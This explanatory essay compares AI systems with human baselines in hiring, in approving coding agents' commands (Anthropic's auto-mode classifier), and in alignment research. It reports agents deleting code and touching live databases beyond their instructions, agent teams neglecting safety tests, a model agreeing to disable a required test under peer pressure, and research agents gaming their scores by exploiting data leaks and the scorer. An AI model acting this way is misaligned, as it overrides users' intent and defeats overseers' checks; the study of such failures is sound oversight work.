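Even if an audit found that a model makes half as many mistakes as recruiters, it might be a bad idea for every employer to use it. Suppose that 100,000 good applicants each apply to the same five employers, and that each employer's recruiter wrongly rejects 20 percent of them. If the recruiters' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 percent, which comes to about 32 people.

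The employers then replace their recruiters with one shared model that wrongly rejects 10 percent of good applicants. Wrongful rejections drop by half, from 100,000 to 50,000, but the same 10,000 people receive all of them. As a result, the number of good applicants rejected by every employer rises about 300-fold.

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that it can hurt employers as well as applicants. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use.

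Suppose only one of three candidates is suitable. A recruiter ranks that candidate first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm's figures are 65, 20 and 15 percent.

- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its first and second choices. One of them gets the suitable candidate 85 percent of the time.
- If both use recruiters, the first firm succeeds 60 percent of the time. When it fails, the second firm has a fresh opinion of the two remaining candidates, which is right 70 percent of the time. One of them therefore gets the suitable candidate 88 percent of the time (60 + 0.4 × 70).

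Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whichever its rival uses. If the rival uses a recruiter, the firm gets the suitable candidate 47.5 percent of the time with the algorithm and 44 percent without it. If the rival uses the algorithm, the figures are 42.5 and 42.3 percent. Both firms therefore adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, if the errors in rankings meet two conditions, then for any level of human accuracy some algorithm has this effect. The result doesn't apply to every better algorithm. In this example, the firms would gain from sharing one that put the suitable candidate in its top two more than 88 percent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare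 there.

### How independent recruiters are

The figure of 32 people is too low, because recruiters share prejudices. Suppose that all five recruiters dislike some trait, such as a foreign accent, that a tenth of the good applicants have. Each recruiter wrongly rejects 65 percent of these applicants and 15 percent of the others, so the average is still 20 percent. All five then reject about 1,170 good applicants, nearly all of whom have the trait. That is 36 times as many as before, but far fewer than the 10,000 whom the shared model shuts out. The recruiters would shut out as many as the model only if half of each recruiter's mistakes fell on the same 10,000 people.

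Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this overlap by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if decisions were independent:

H = share who fail at every employer ÷ product of the employers' failure rates

Independent recruiters have an H of 1, and the prejudiced recruiters have an H of about 36. Hiring managers can agree because they share biases or because they need the same skills. But bias varies between companies. In Kline's experiment, 21 percent of the firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias, so an applicant whom one company treats unfairly may do better at the next.

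To compare H for people and machines, researchers would need several recruiters and several employers' systems to judge the same real applicants separately. They would also need to give some of the rejected applicants a trial to find out whether they could do the job. Otherwise, researchers couldn't distinguish shared mistakes from correct rejections.

In the pymetrics data, 10 percent of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If the decisions had been independent, at the same average rejection rate, the figure would have been about 3 percent. By contrast, when Bommasani and colleagues analysed the responses to Kline's fictitious applicants, the number rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

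This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between software and recruiters. Kline's team made its résumés equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent recruiters would often turn down the same ones. But pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect applications for most of a year. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they can't say how many rejections were mistakes.

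Buying screening models from different suppliers may not do much to keep employers from rejecting the same applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen language model ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms' preferences were random and independent. Some of the agreement between models may have been justified.

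Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the assumption that employers accept everyone above a fixed standard. If the number of jobs is fixed, the first employer hires the candidate the model ranks highest, and the next employer hires the second. As many people find work as before, though not necessarily the same people. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one ranking determines all the hiring decisions.

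This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment. It is less helpful to a good applicant near the bottom of the shared ranking, who might have been lucky with another recruiter and may be near the bottom again next year. Some employers also do judge applicants against a fixed standard rather than against each other. PSG's recruiters did, which is partly why better interviews could increase the number of offers.

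### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 the federal court in Northern California provisionally let other applicants join his age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. She also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

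Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's latest filings. On November 10, 2026, the company asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of people. It argues that its customers made the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

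Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't. That is weak evidence of fairness, because most job applications end that way. Rejection rates by age would be more informative, but the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages.

These arguments don't depend on whether Workday's software is fairer than recruiters. Under Title VII, the main American law against job discrimination by race or sex, the four-fifths guideline compares the selection rates of different groups within the same selection process. Suppose recruiters select 50 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.6. Software that selects 50 and 38 percent is fairer, but its ratio of 0.76 is below four-fifths and can still prompt an investigation. If recruiters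 had selected both groups at the same rate, software with a ratio of 0.84 would be less fair than they were but would still meet the guideline.

A low ratio doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it also matters whether a less discriminatory algorithm or procedure would have met the same business need. Recruiters could be that alternative, so their performance may matter too. If they were fairer than the software and met the same need, that would count against an employer that had passed them over. But showing that people are biased too, a defence often made for bail algorithms, would not by itself excuse the software.

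The test may change because a 2025 executive order from President Trump put this kind of liability, known as disparate impact, under review. Mobley's age claim falls under a separate statute. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and these also compare groups of applicants rather than the software with recruiters. The city's guidance appears to let a vendor pool data from many employers, which could hide gaps like those Bommasani and colleagues found in individual jobs.

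## An AI classifier against people approving an agent's commands

In the earlier cases, judges, doctors and recruiters still made the final decisions when they used AI. In software development, AI is now also taking over the job of checking an AI agent's commands.

A coding agent is an AI system that programs on a person's computer by editing files, running commands and connecting to the internet. Some of its commands can do serious damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents at the company that deleted shared versions of code after misreading an instruction, and that tried to alter a live database. Anthropic therefore had its coding agent, Claude Code, ask the user for permission before most actions that could cause such harm.

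On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that a second model, the classifier, now reviews actions "instead of you". The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then judges whether a command is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

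Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts" on every measure. This is the better-than-human argument, with the status quo openly stated as the baseline.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

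The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
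| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve a command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is only six more than the classifier stopped alone, so there is slight complementarity, but the user would have to go back to answering every request.

The second check adds so little partly because the testers' errors are correlated with the classifier's. If they were independent, the testers would have refused 13.6 percent of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 16, but they refused only 5 percent. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few dozen, one or two unusual commands could produce this pattern, and the 89 percent would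 also be less certain than is usual for a sample of 1,053.

People missed 910 dangerous commands and the classifier missed 116, so dangerous commands would have to become about 7.8 times as common before the classifier missed as many as people did. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more proposed code changes. If dangerous commands also increased by 25 percent, from 1,000 to 1,250, the classifier would miss about 138 of the 1,250, while people would have missed about 864 of the original 1,000.

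But auto mode also makes much larger growth possible. Vorwerck explains in *Running auto mode in production* (2026) that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. A developer who used to supervise one agent and now leaves ten running overnight would exceed the 7.8-fold limit if each agent attempts dangerous commands as often as the first one did.

### A worn-out baseline

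The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve many mostly harmless actions pay less attention over time.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the result, though, because even fresh testers missed 83 percent. Another likely reason is that they had little to lose, since neither the code nor the computer that a bad command would have damaged was theirs.

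Working developers have more at stake, and they describe themselves as more careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48 percent said they read requests carefully, and 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But 34 percent said they skim, 21 percent said they approve by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are in such surveys. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read the requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to stop the requests.

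Anthropic also points out that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which is more telling. They evidently do read when the decisions are few and the subject matters to them. Many of those rejections are probably changes of mind rather than caught mistakes, so the 39 percent measures attention, not accuracy. Still, it suggests that the study compared the classifier with people on the part of the job they do worst.

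People did much better at checking requests in two other experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and gave different groups different versions of the prompt. The best version restated the user's original limits and explained what the request would do when combined with the agent's earlier steps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

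| | Bad requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early in a session | about 17% | not published |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | about 5% | not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best prompt | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, user approves every action | 60% | 6% |

The classifier's 89 percent is higher than any of these figures, but the size of its lead over people depends heavily on which row of the table it is compared with. Compared with reviewers who miss 24 percent of dangerous commands, the classifier could face only 2.2 times as many such commands, instead of 7.8 times, before it let through as many as they do.

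The higher figures come from tests that kept people alert. Sessions were short, and a third to a half of the requests were bad, whereas a developer may go for weeks without seeing a bad one. The tests also defined "bad" differently. One of Yan's seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of 34 people approved it, perhaps because they welcomed the help. These experiments show that people can recognise many bad requests when looking for them, but not that they would stay alert throughout a year of work.

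Better prompts also take longer to answer. The median decision took 33 seconds with Hossain's best version, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt. A developer who answers 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. At the error rate in the table, the developer would also refuse about 14 harmless requests.

Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily make them stricter. Yan tested an AI reviewer that approved the actions that looked safe and sent the rest to the user. The reviewer sent users all seven of the unrequested actions, but users approved them 46 percent of the time. Auto mode also returns some decisions to the user, and the quality of those decisions will depend on how closely the user is paying attention.

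### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for either the people or the classifier in the tester study. This is a serious omission because a checker could catch every dangerous command simply by refusing all commands.

In March 2026, the company gave figures for an earlier version of the classifier, which works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage reconsiders what it flagged. On real commands from Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. But the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. The classifier's designers can therefore catch more dangerous actions if they accept more interruptions, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. The 0.4 percent figure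 probably doesn't apply exactly to the version that caught 89 percent in August.

The miss rate also varies with the test:

- In the tester study, the classifier missed 11 percent of clearly dangerous commands.
- In March, it missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which a real agent had gone further than its user wanted. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.
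- It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 invented attempts to send private data elsewhere.
- Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it with invented attacks designed to make it fail. It missed 12 percent at first and 7 percent after Anthropic had strengthened it.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher miss rate in an independent stress test of deliberately ambiguous tasks.

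The 52 real cases are the most informative because they come from actual use. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code) may mean only the copies on her own computer. She knows what she meant, but the agent and the classifier both have to infer it from the same few words. Both also run on Claude models, so they may well make the same wrong guess.

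The people in the tester study did not have this advantage, because the commands were clearly dangerous whatever anyone had intended and the testers had no plans of their own for the project. The study is good evidence that a classifier notices blatant damage more reliably than a bored person does. It is much weaker evidence about actions that are harmful only because the user wanted something else. In those cases a person has information that the classifier lacks, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did.

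Anthropic concedes part of this. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In effect, the company uses the status quo baseline to choose the default and the best-practice baseline for the most dangerous work.

Many users had no working check on the agent's commands before auto mode. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and that nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had set rules that allowed almost any command. For these users, the fair comparison is between the classifier and no check, so any classifier that stops some dangerous commands is an improvement. If people stop 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in three-quarters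 of sessions and none in the rest, they stop only about 10 percent overall.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests that failures of user review contribute to much of the harm agents do. They were a factor in 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files, and in 80 of those 105 the user had turned on automatic approval.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison with human approval used real sessions rather than an artificial setting. In May and June 2026, the company examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from customers who had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Actions the user hadn't explicitly requested caused harm as bad as deleting rows from a live database in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4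 percent of those in auto mode.

This study has a considerable advantage over the tester study because it covers real users working with real code. But the users were not assigned to auto mode at random. It was optional at the time, and those who chose it may have been more experienced or may have used it for safer work, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. It could also look more dangerous than it is, since sessions in auto mode probably run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm.

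The percentages also don't show how often each kind of session was flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. About 6 of the flagged manual sessions and 7 of the flagged auto mode sessions would then involve serious unintended harm. Auto mode would have the worse record overall, even though a smaller share of its flagged sessions were harmful. This would require auto mode sessions to be flagged at least 2.6 times as often as manual ones, which may be unlikely, but Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates.

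The model that graded the sessions had to decide whether the user had asked for each action, the judgment the classifier most often gets wrong. If the two make the same mistakes, the grader will miss some of the harm that the classifier let through, and auto mode will look safer than it is. Human graders could check a sample of the sessions for these shared mistakes.

Anthropic also reports that in an outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack its agents through hostile content succeeded in auto mode. The classifier can explain little of that result, because only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded on average with all permission checks off. The evaluation also didn't include human reviewers. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve things. But he points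 to the 11 percent that the classifier missed and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile content.

### AI agents that leave the checking to others

A classifier doesn't get tired, but AI systems can neglect checks for other reasons. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. Each agent or team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

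With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Anthropic models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was only about 1 point for one of the other models and about 5 points for another, so in this task the gap was larger for the more capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, the share of sick patients caught was about 24 percentage points higher for single agents' programs, but the difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing.

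Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to give the whole team a written safety specification. This also worked best when the teams built a news recommender. In that task, however, neglected checks explained less of the gap, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap instead of the largest. The experiments used only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

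AI reviewers can also give in to pressure. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a teammate asked Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required software test. The model agreed in 22 percent of runs, and in 43 to 48 percent when four or more other teammates supported the request.

Auto mode's classifier has some protection against both problems. It has one explicit job and the power to block actions, so it is more like the safety lead than a colleague asked for a review. It also can't read the agents' arguments. But it judges actions one at a time. Every command that went into the sepsis program could have been harmless by itself, and the harm appeared only when someone ran the finished program on patients' records. A company that stops asking people to approve commands still has to make a person or an agent responsible for testing the result.

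### What else a human check is for

The comparison so far has treated a human reviewer as a detector of dangerous commands. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists roles besides correcting errors, including helping a system cope with failure, helping justify its decisions, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, and providing accountability. Dignity hardly matters when the decision is whether to delete a file, though it matters a great deal in a bail decision. Accountability matters for an agent's commands as well as for bail, because a customer whose database an agent has wiped will want to know who allowed it.

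Under manual approval, the developer who clicked "approve" seems to be responsible for the command. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives reasons to doubt this. Green reviewed 41 laws and policy documents that require or recommend human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made without any human involvement, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. According to Green, most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, partly because of automation bias and partly because they override algorithms in the wrong cases. Agencies also often ask staff to catch the mistakes of an algorithm that was adopted because it predicts better than they do.

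Green argues that such oversight fails to help and also does harm, because it gives the public a false sense of security and shifts blame from the people who chose the system to those who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

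The 13.6 percent result supports Green's first complaint. A company whose developers approve every command may believe it has a safeguard when it has very little protection. The second complaint also applies, since a developer who approves a dangerous command after 80 harmless ones is formally responsible for a mistake that the design of the prompts made likely. But Green's evidence comes from government, where the person harmed is usually someone other than the reviewer and often can't undo the decision. Developers often risk their own work and may have a backup.

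Auto mode removes this doubtful form of accountability and doesn't replace it. The developer never saw the command, the employer may only have accepted the default setting, and Anthropic warns that the classifier does not eliminate risk. An employer could assign responsibility in advance by naming someone to decide which systems its agents may access in auto mode and to answer for the result.

The failure of human approval also doesn't prove that the agent should go ahead with AI approval instead. Green argues that if an algorithm is too unreliable to use without oversight, and the oversight doesn't work, its owners should improve it or stop using it. A milder option for coding agents is to limit the damage they can do. Willison responds to auto mode by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Many developers already work this way. In the survey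 by Salerno and colleagues, half said they set limits before the agent starts, 69 percent interrupt or redirect it while it works, and 52 percent check the result at the end. Auto mode leaves these human checks in place, and they probably suit people better than approving commands one by one.

Green would also require agencies to show that their human oversight works before they rely on it. A company that keeps manual approval for its live systems could use the vendor's method to do this with little extra work. It would occasionally replace the text of a harmless request with a dangerous command, make sure nothing dangerous could run, and count how many of these commands its reviewers refuse.

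## AI agents against human alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In two experiments in 2026, agents came up with their own methods, tested them and scored higher than human researchers. Both experiments used problems that a machine can score, but much alignment research can't be scored this way.

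### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, without always being able to tell which of the systems' answers are right. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model takes the place of people in training a stronger one.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. A weak model read pairs of chatbot replies and labelled one reply in each pair as better, often wrongly. The task was to use these labels to train a model about eight times as large to recognise good replies without copying the weak model's mistakes.

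The score is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (accuracy with the method − accuracy of the weak teacher) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would pick it 80 percent of the time after training on correct labels. The possible gain is 20 percentage points. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6 percent gains 4.6 of those points, so its PGR is 0.23. A method that brings it to 79.4 percent has a PGR of 0.97. If the strong model ends up worse than its teacher, the PGR is negative.

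### Two people and nine agents

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, including computing. The agents shared their findings and code with one another and could have their work scored any number of times.

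This human baseline would do badly on the checklist that Wei, Paskov and colleagues use to review such comparisons. It comes from only two people, who were setting a score for their own system to beat. Nothing suggests that they held back, but they had little reason to get the highest score they could. They were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The 0.23 is therefore the result of a week spent tuning earlier methods, not the best that two researchers could do on the problem.

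If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time. The costs may have been closer. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, 112 hours would cost $16,800, plus the cost of the computing they used.

The agents also started from the humans' work, because Wen and colleagues gave them the code for the tuned methods. People also suggested a different, deliberately vague starting direction to each agent. Without those suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). That is a little under 0.7, so the suggestions seem to have added more to the agents' score than the whole human baseline.

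A fairer test would have given the two people another five days to try their own ideas, and started some agents without the humans' code. The agents might well have won anyway, since their score of 0.97 left almost nothing to recover. But the published figures can't show how much of their lead came from better research and how much from the extra time and the humans' code.

Wen and colleagues give a reason for using agents that holds even if the agents don't outperform human researchers. They say there are far more promising ideas than researchers to test them, and that giving agents the well-specified problems would free people to work on vaguer ones. For an idea that nobody would otherwise have tested, the no-service baseline applies, and the agents only have to produce results that are worth the time it takes to check them. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the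 agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with the solutions themselves would have.

### Gaming the score, and the test on a production model

The agents' results needed checking because the agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers, which let them ignore the teacher. Others used the scoring system to work out the correct labels, or ran a method many times and kept the luckiest result. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block the earlier ones.

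Even if the agents reached 0.97 without cheating, that score is probably too high, because they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on other kinds of data, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still about twice the human baseline for code. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse than its teacher on code.

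The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. According to Wen and colleagues' more detailed account, this method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, so the trial doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done. Anthropic's summary nevertheless calls it the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning one.

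Wen and colleagues suspect their set-up was at fault, because they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. One unsuccessful trial doesn't prove that the agents' ideas are useless for large models, but it shows that a high score on two small models isn't enough reason to use a method on a commercial one.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

The August study has a larger human baseline and a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (users tricking a model into helping with something harmful). The paper's earlier version had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

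For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and then proposed and tested training methods for up to 48 hours. Three to five benchmarks measured the failure. On each one, the score was the share of the distance between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

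Chen and colleagues combined the results on the three benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies together the share of the gap closed on each and takes the cube root. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 60 percent. They also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

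For the human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers through the data company Surge AI. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to write a plan specifying the training objective and the data. They could use AI to find papers and write up the plan, but the idea had to be their own. Another expert reviewed each plan, and Chen's team then carried it out, training the model three times from different random starting points.

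The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The size of the lead varied:

| Share of the safety gap closed | Agents' best method | Best human idea | Number of human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | 68% | 6 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% | 7 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% | 4 |

Anthropic's announcement features a much larger lead on deception, 85 percent against 20. The 85 percent is the average of the agents' best methods over several runs, whereas the 20 percent is the average of all six human ideas, so bad ideas lower only the human average. The like-for-like figures are the 82 and 68 percent in the table.

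Comparing the best agent method with the best human method still favours the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods per failure while people submitted between one and seven. Suppose people and agents are equally good, and the scores of their ideas follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of four human ideas would then score about 30 percent, and the best of 150 agent ideas about 46 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards.

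Some of the agents' advantage is real, though. A developer who needs a training method wants the best one available, and agents can try many more methods than human researchers can. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the cost of training the models. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours and produces one untested plan in that time.

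The greater problem is that the researchers couldn't test their plans. The score was a geometric mean, so a plan that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. An agent could find out which benchmark was responsible and try again, but a researcher never learned of the flaw. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero.

The best human plan for deception shows how much testing can matter. It and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The researcher described the plan's settings as "starting values to tune", but nobody tuned them. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so that the model would learn to correct only the false one.

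Experienced researchers normally run experiments and revise their ideas, so this baseline represents neither best practice nor the status quo. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for methods and people refining the best ones. They don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time, resources and incentive.

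They also ran 30 teams of agents that each started from one of the human ideas, and 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents may not need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start. The April agents benefited from human suggestions, but those suggestions were meant to keep the agents from all trying the same thing. Every team had read the published literature, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are unnecessary. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used one published technique.

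### What carried over to other tests and models

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In nearly every case, they reduced the misbehaviour in Petri, a tool in which one AI model converses with another to provoke it into misbehaving. These results are much better than April's, although even the larger models tested were small by commercial standards.

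The success depended on people choosing several different benchmarks. Prompt injection attacks hijack a model through instructions hidden in a document or web page. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap. On three others, the same method closed 69 percent of the gap, closed 2 percent, and widened it by 12 percent. In a larger test on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark. Each team improved results on its own benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average to results on the benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

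A higher benchmark score also didn't always mean a safer model. In the Petri conversations about deception, where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' rankings scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods could be chance, but the winner apparently had no advantage in conversation despite its much better benchmark score. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two failures, so this may not be a general pattern, but it is a reason to be cautious about the 14-point lead over the best human idea for deception.

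Another trial compared agents' results with those of Anthropic's normal alignment work. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. They closed 65 percent of its safety gap, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The released version is a demanding baseline, and the agents came close to it with only about 2,400 training examples. But their score comes from the same kind of Petri test they had been trying to improve on, and it covers only the ten failures, while Anthropic's training had to prepare the model for everything its customers might do with it.

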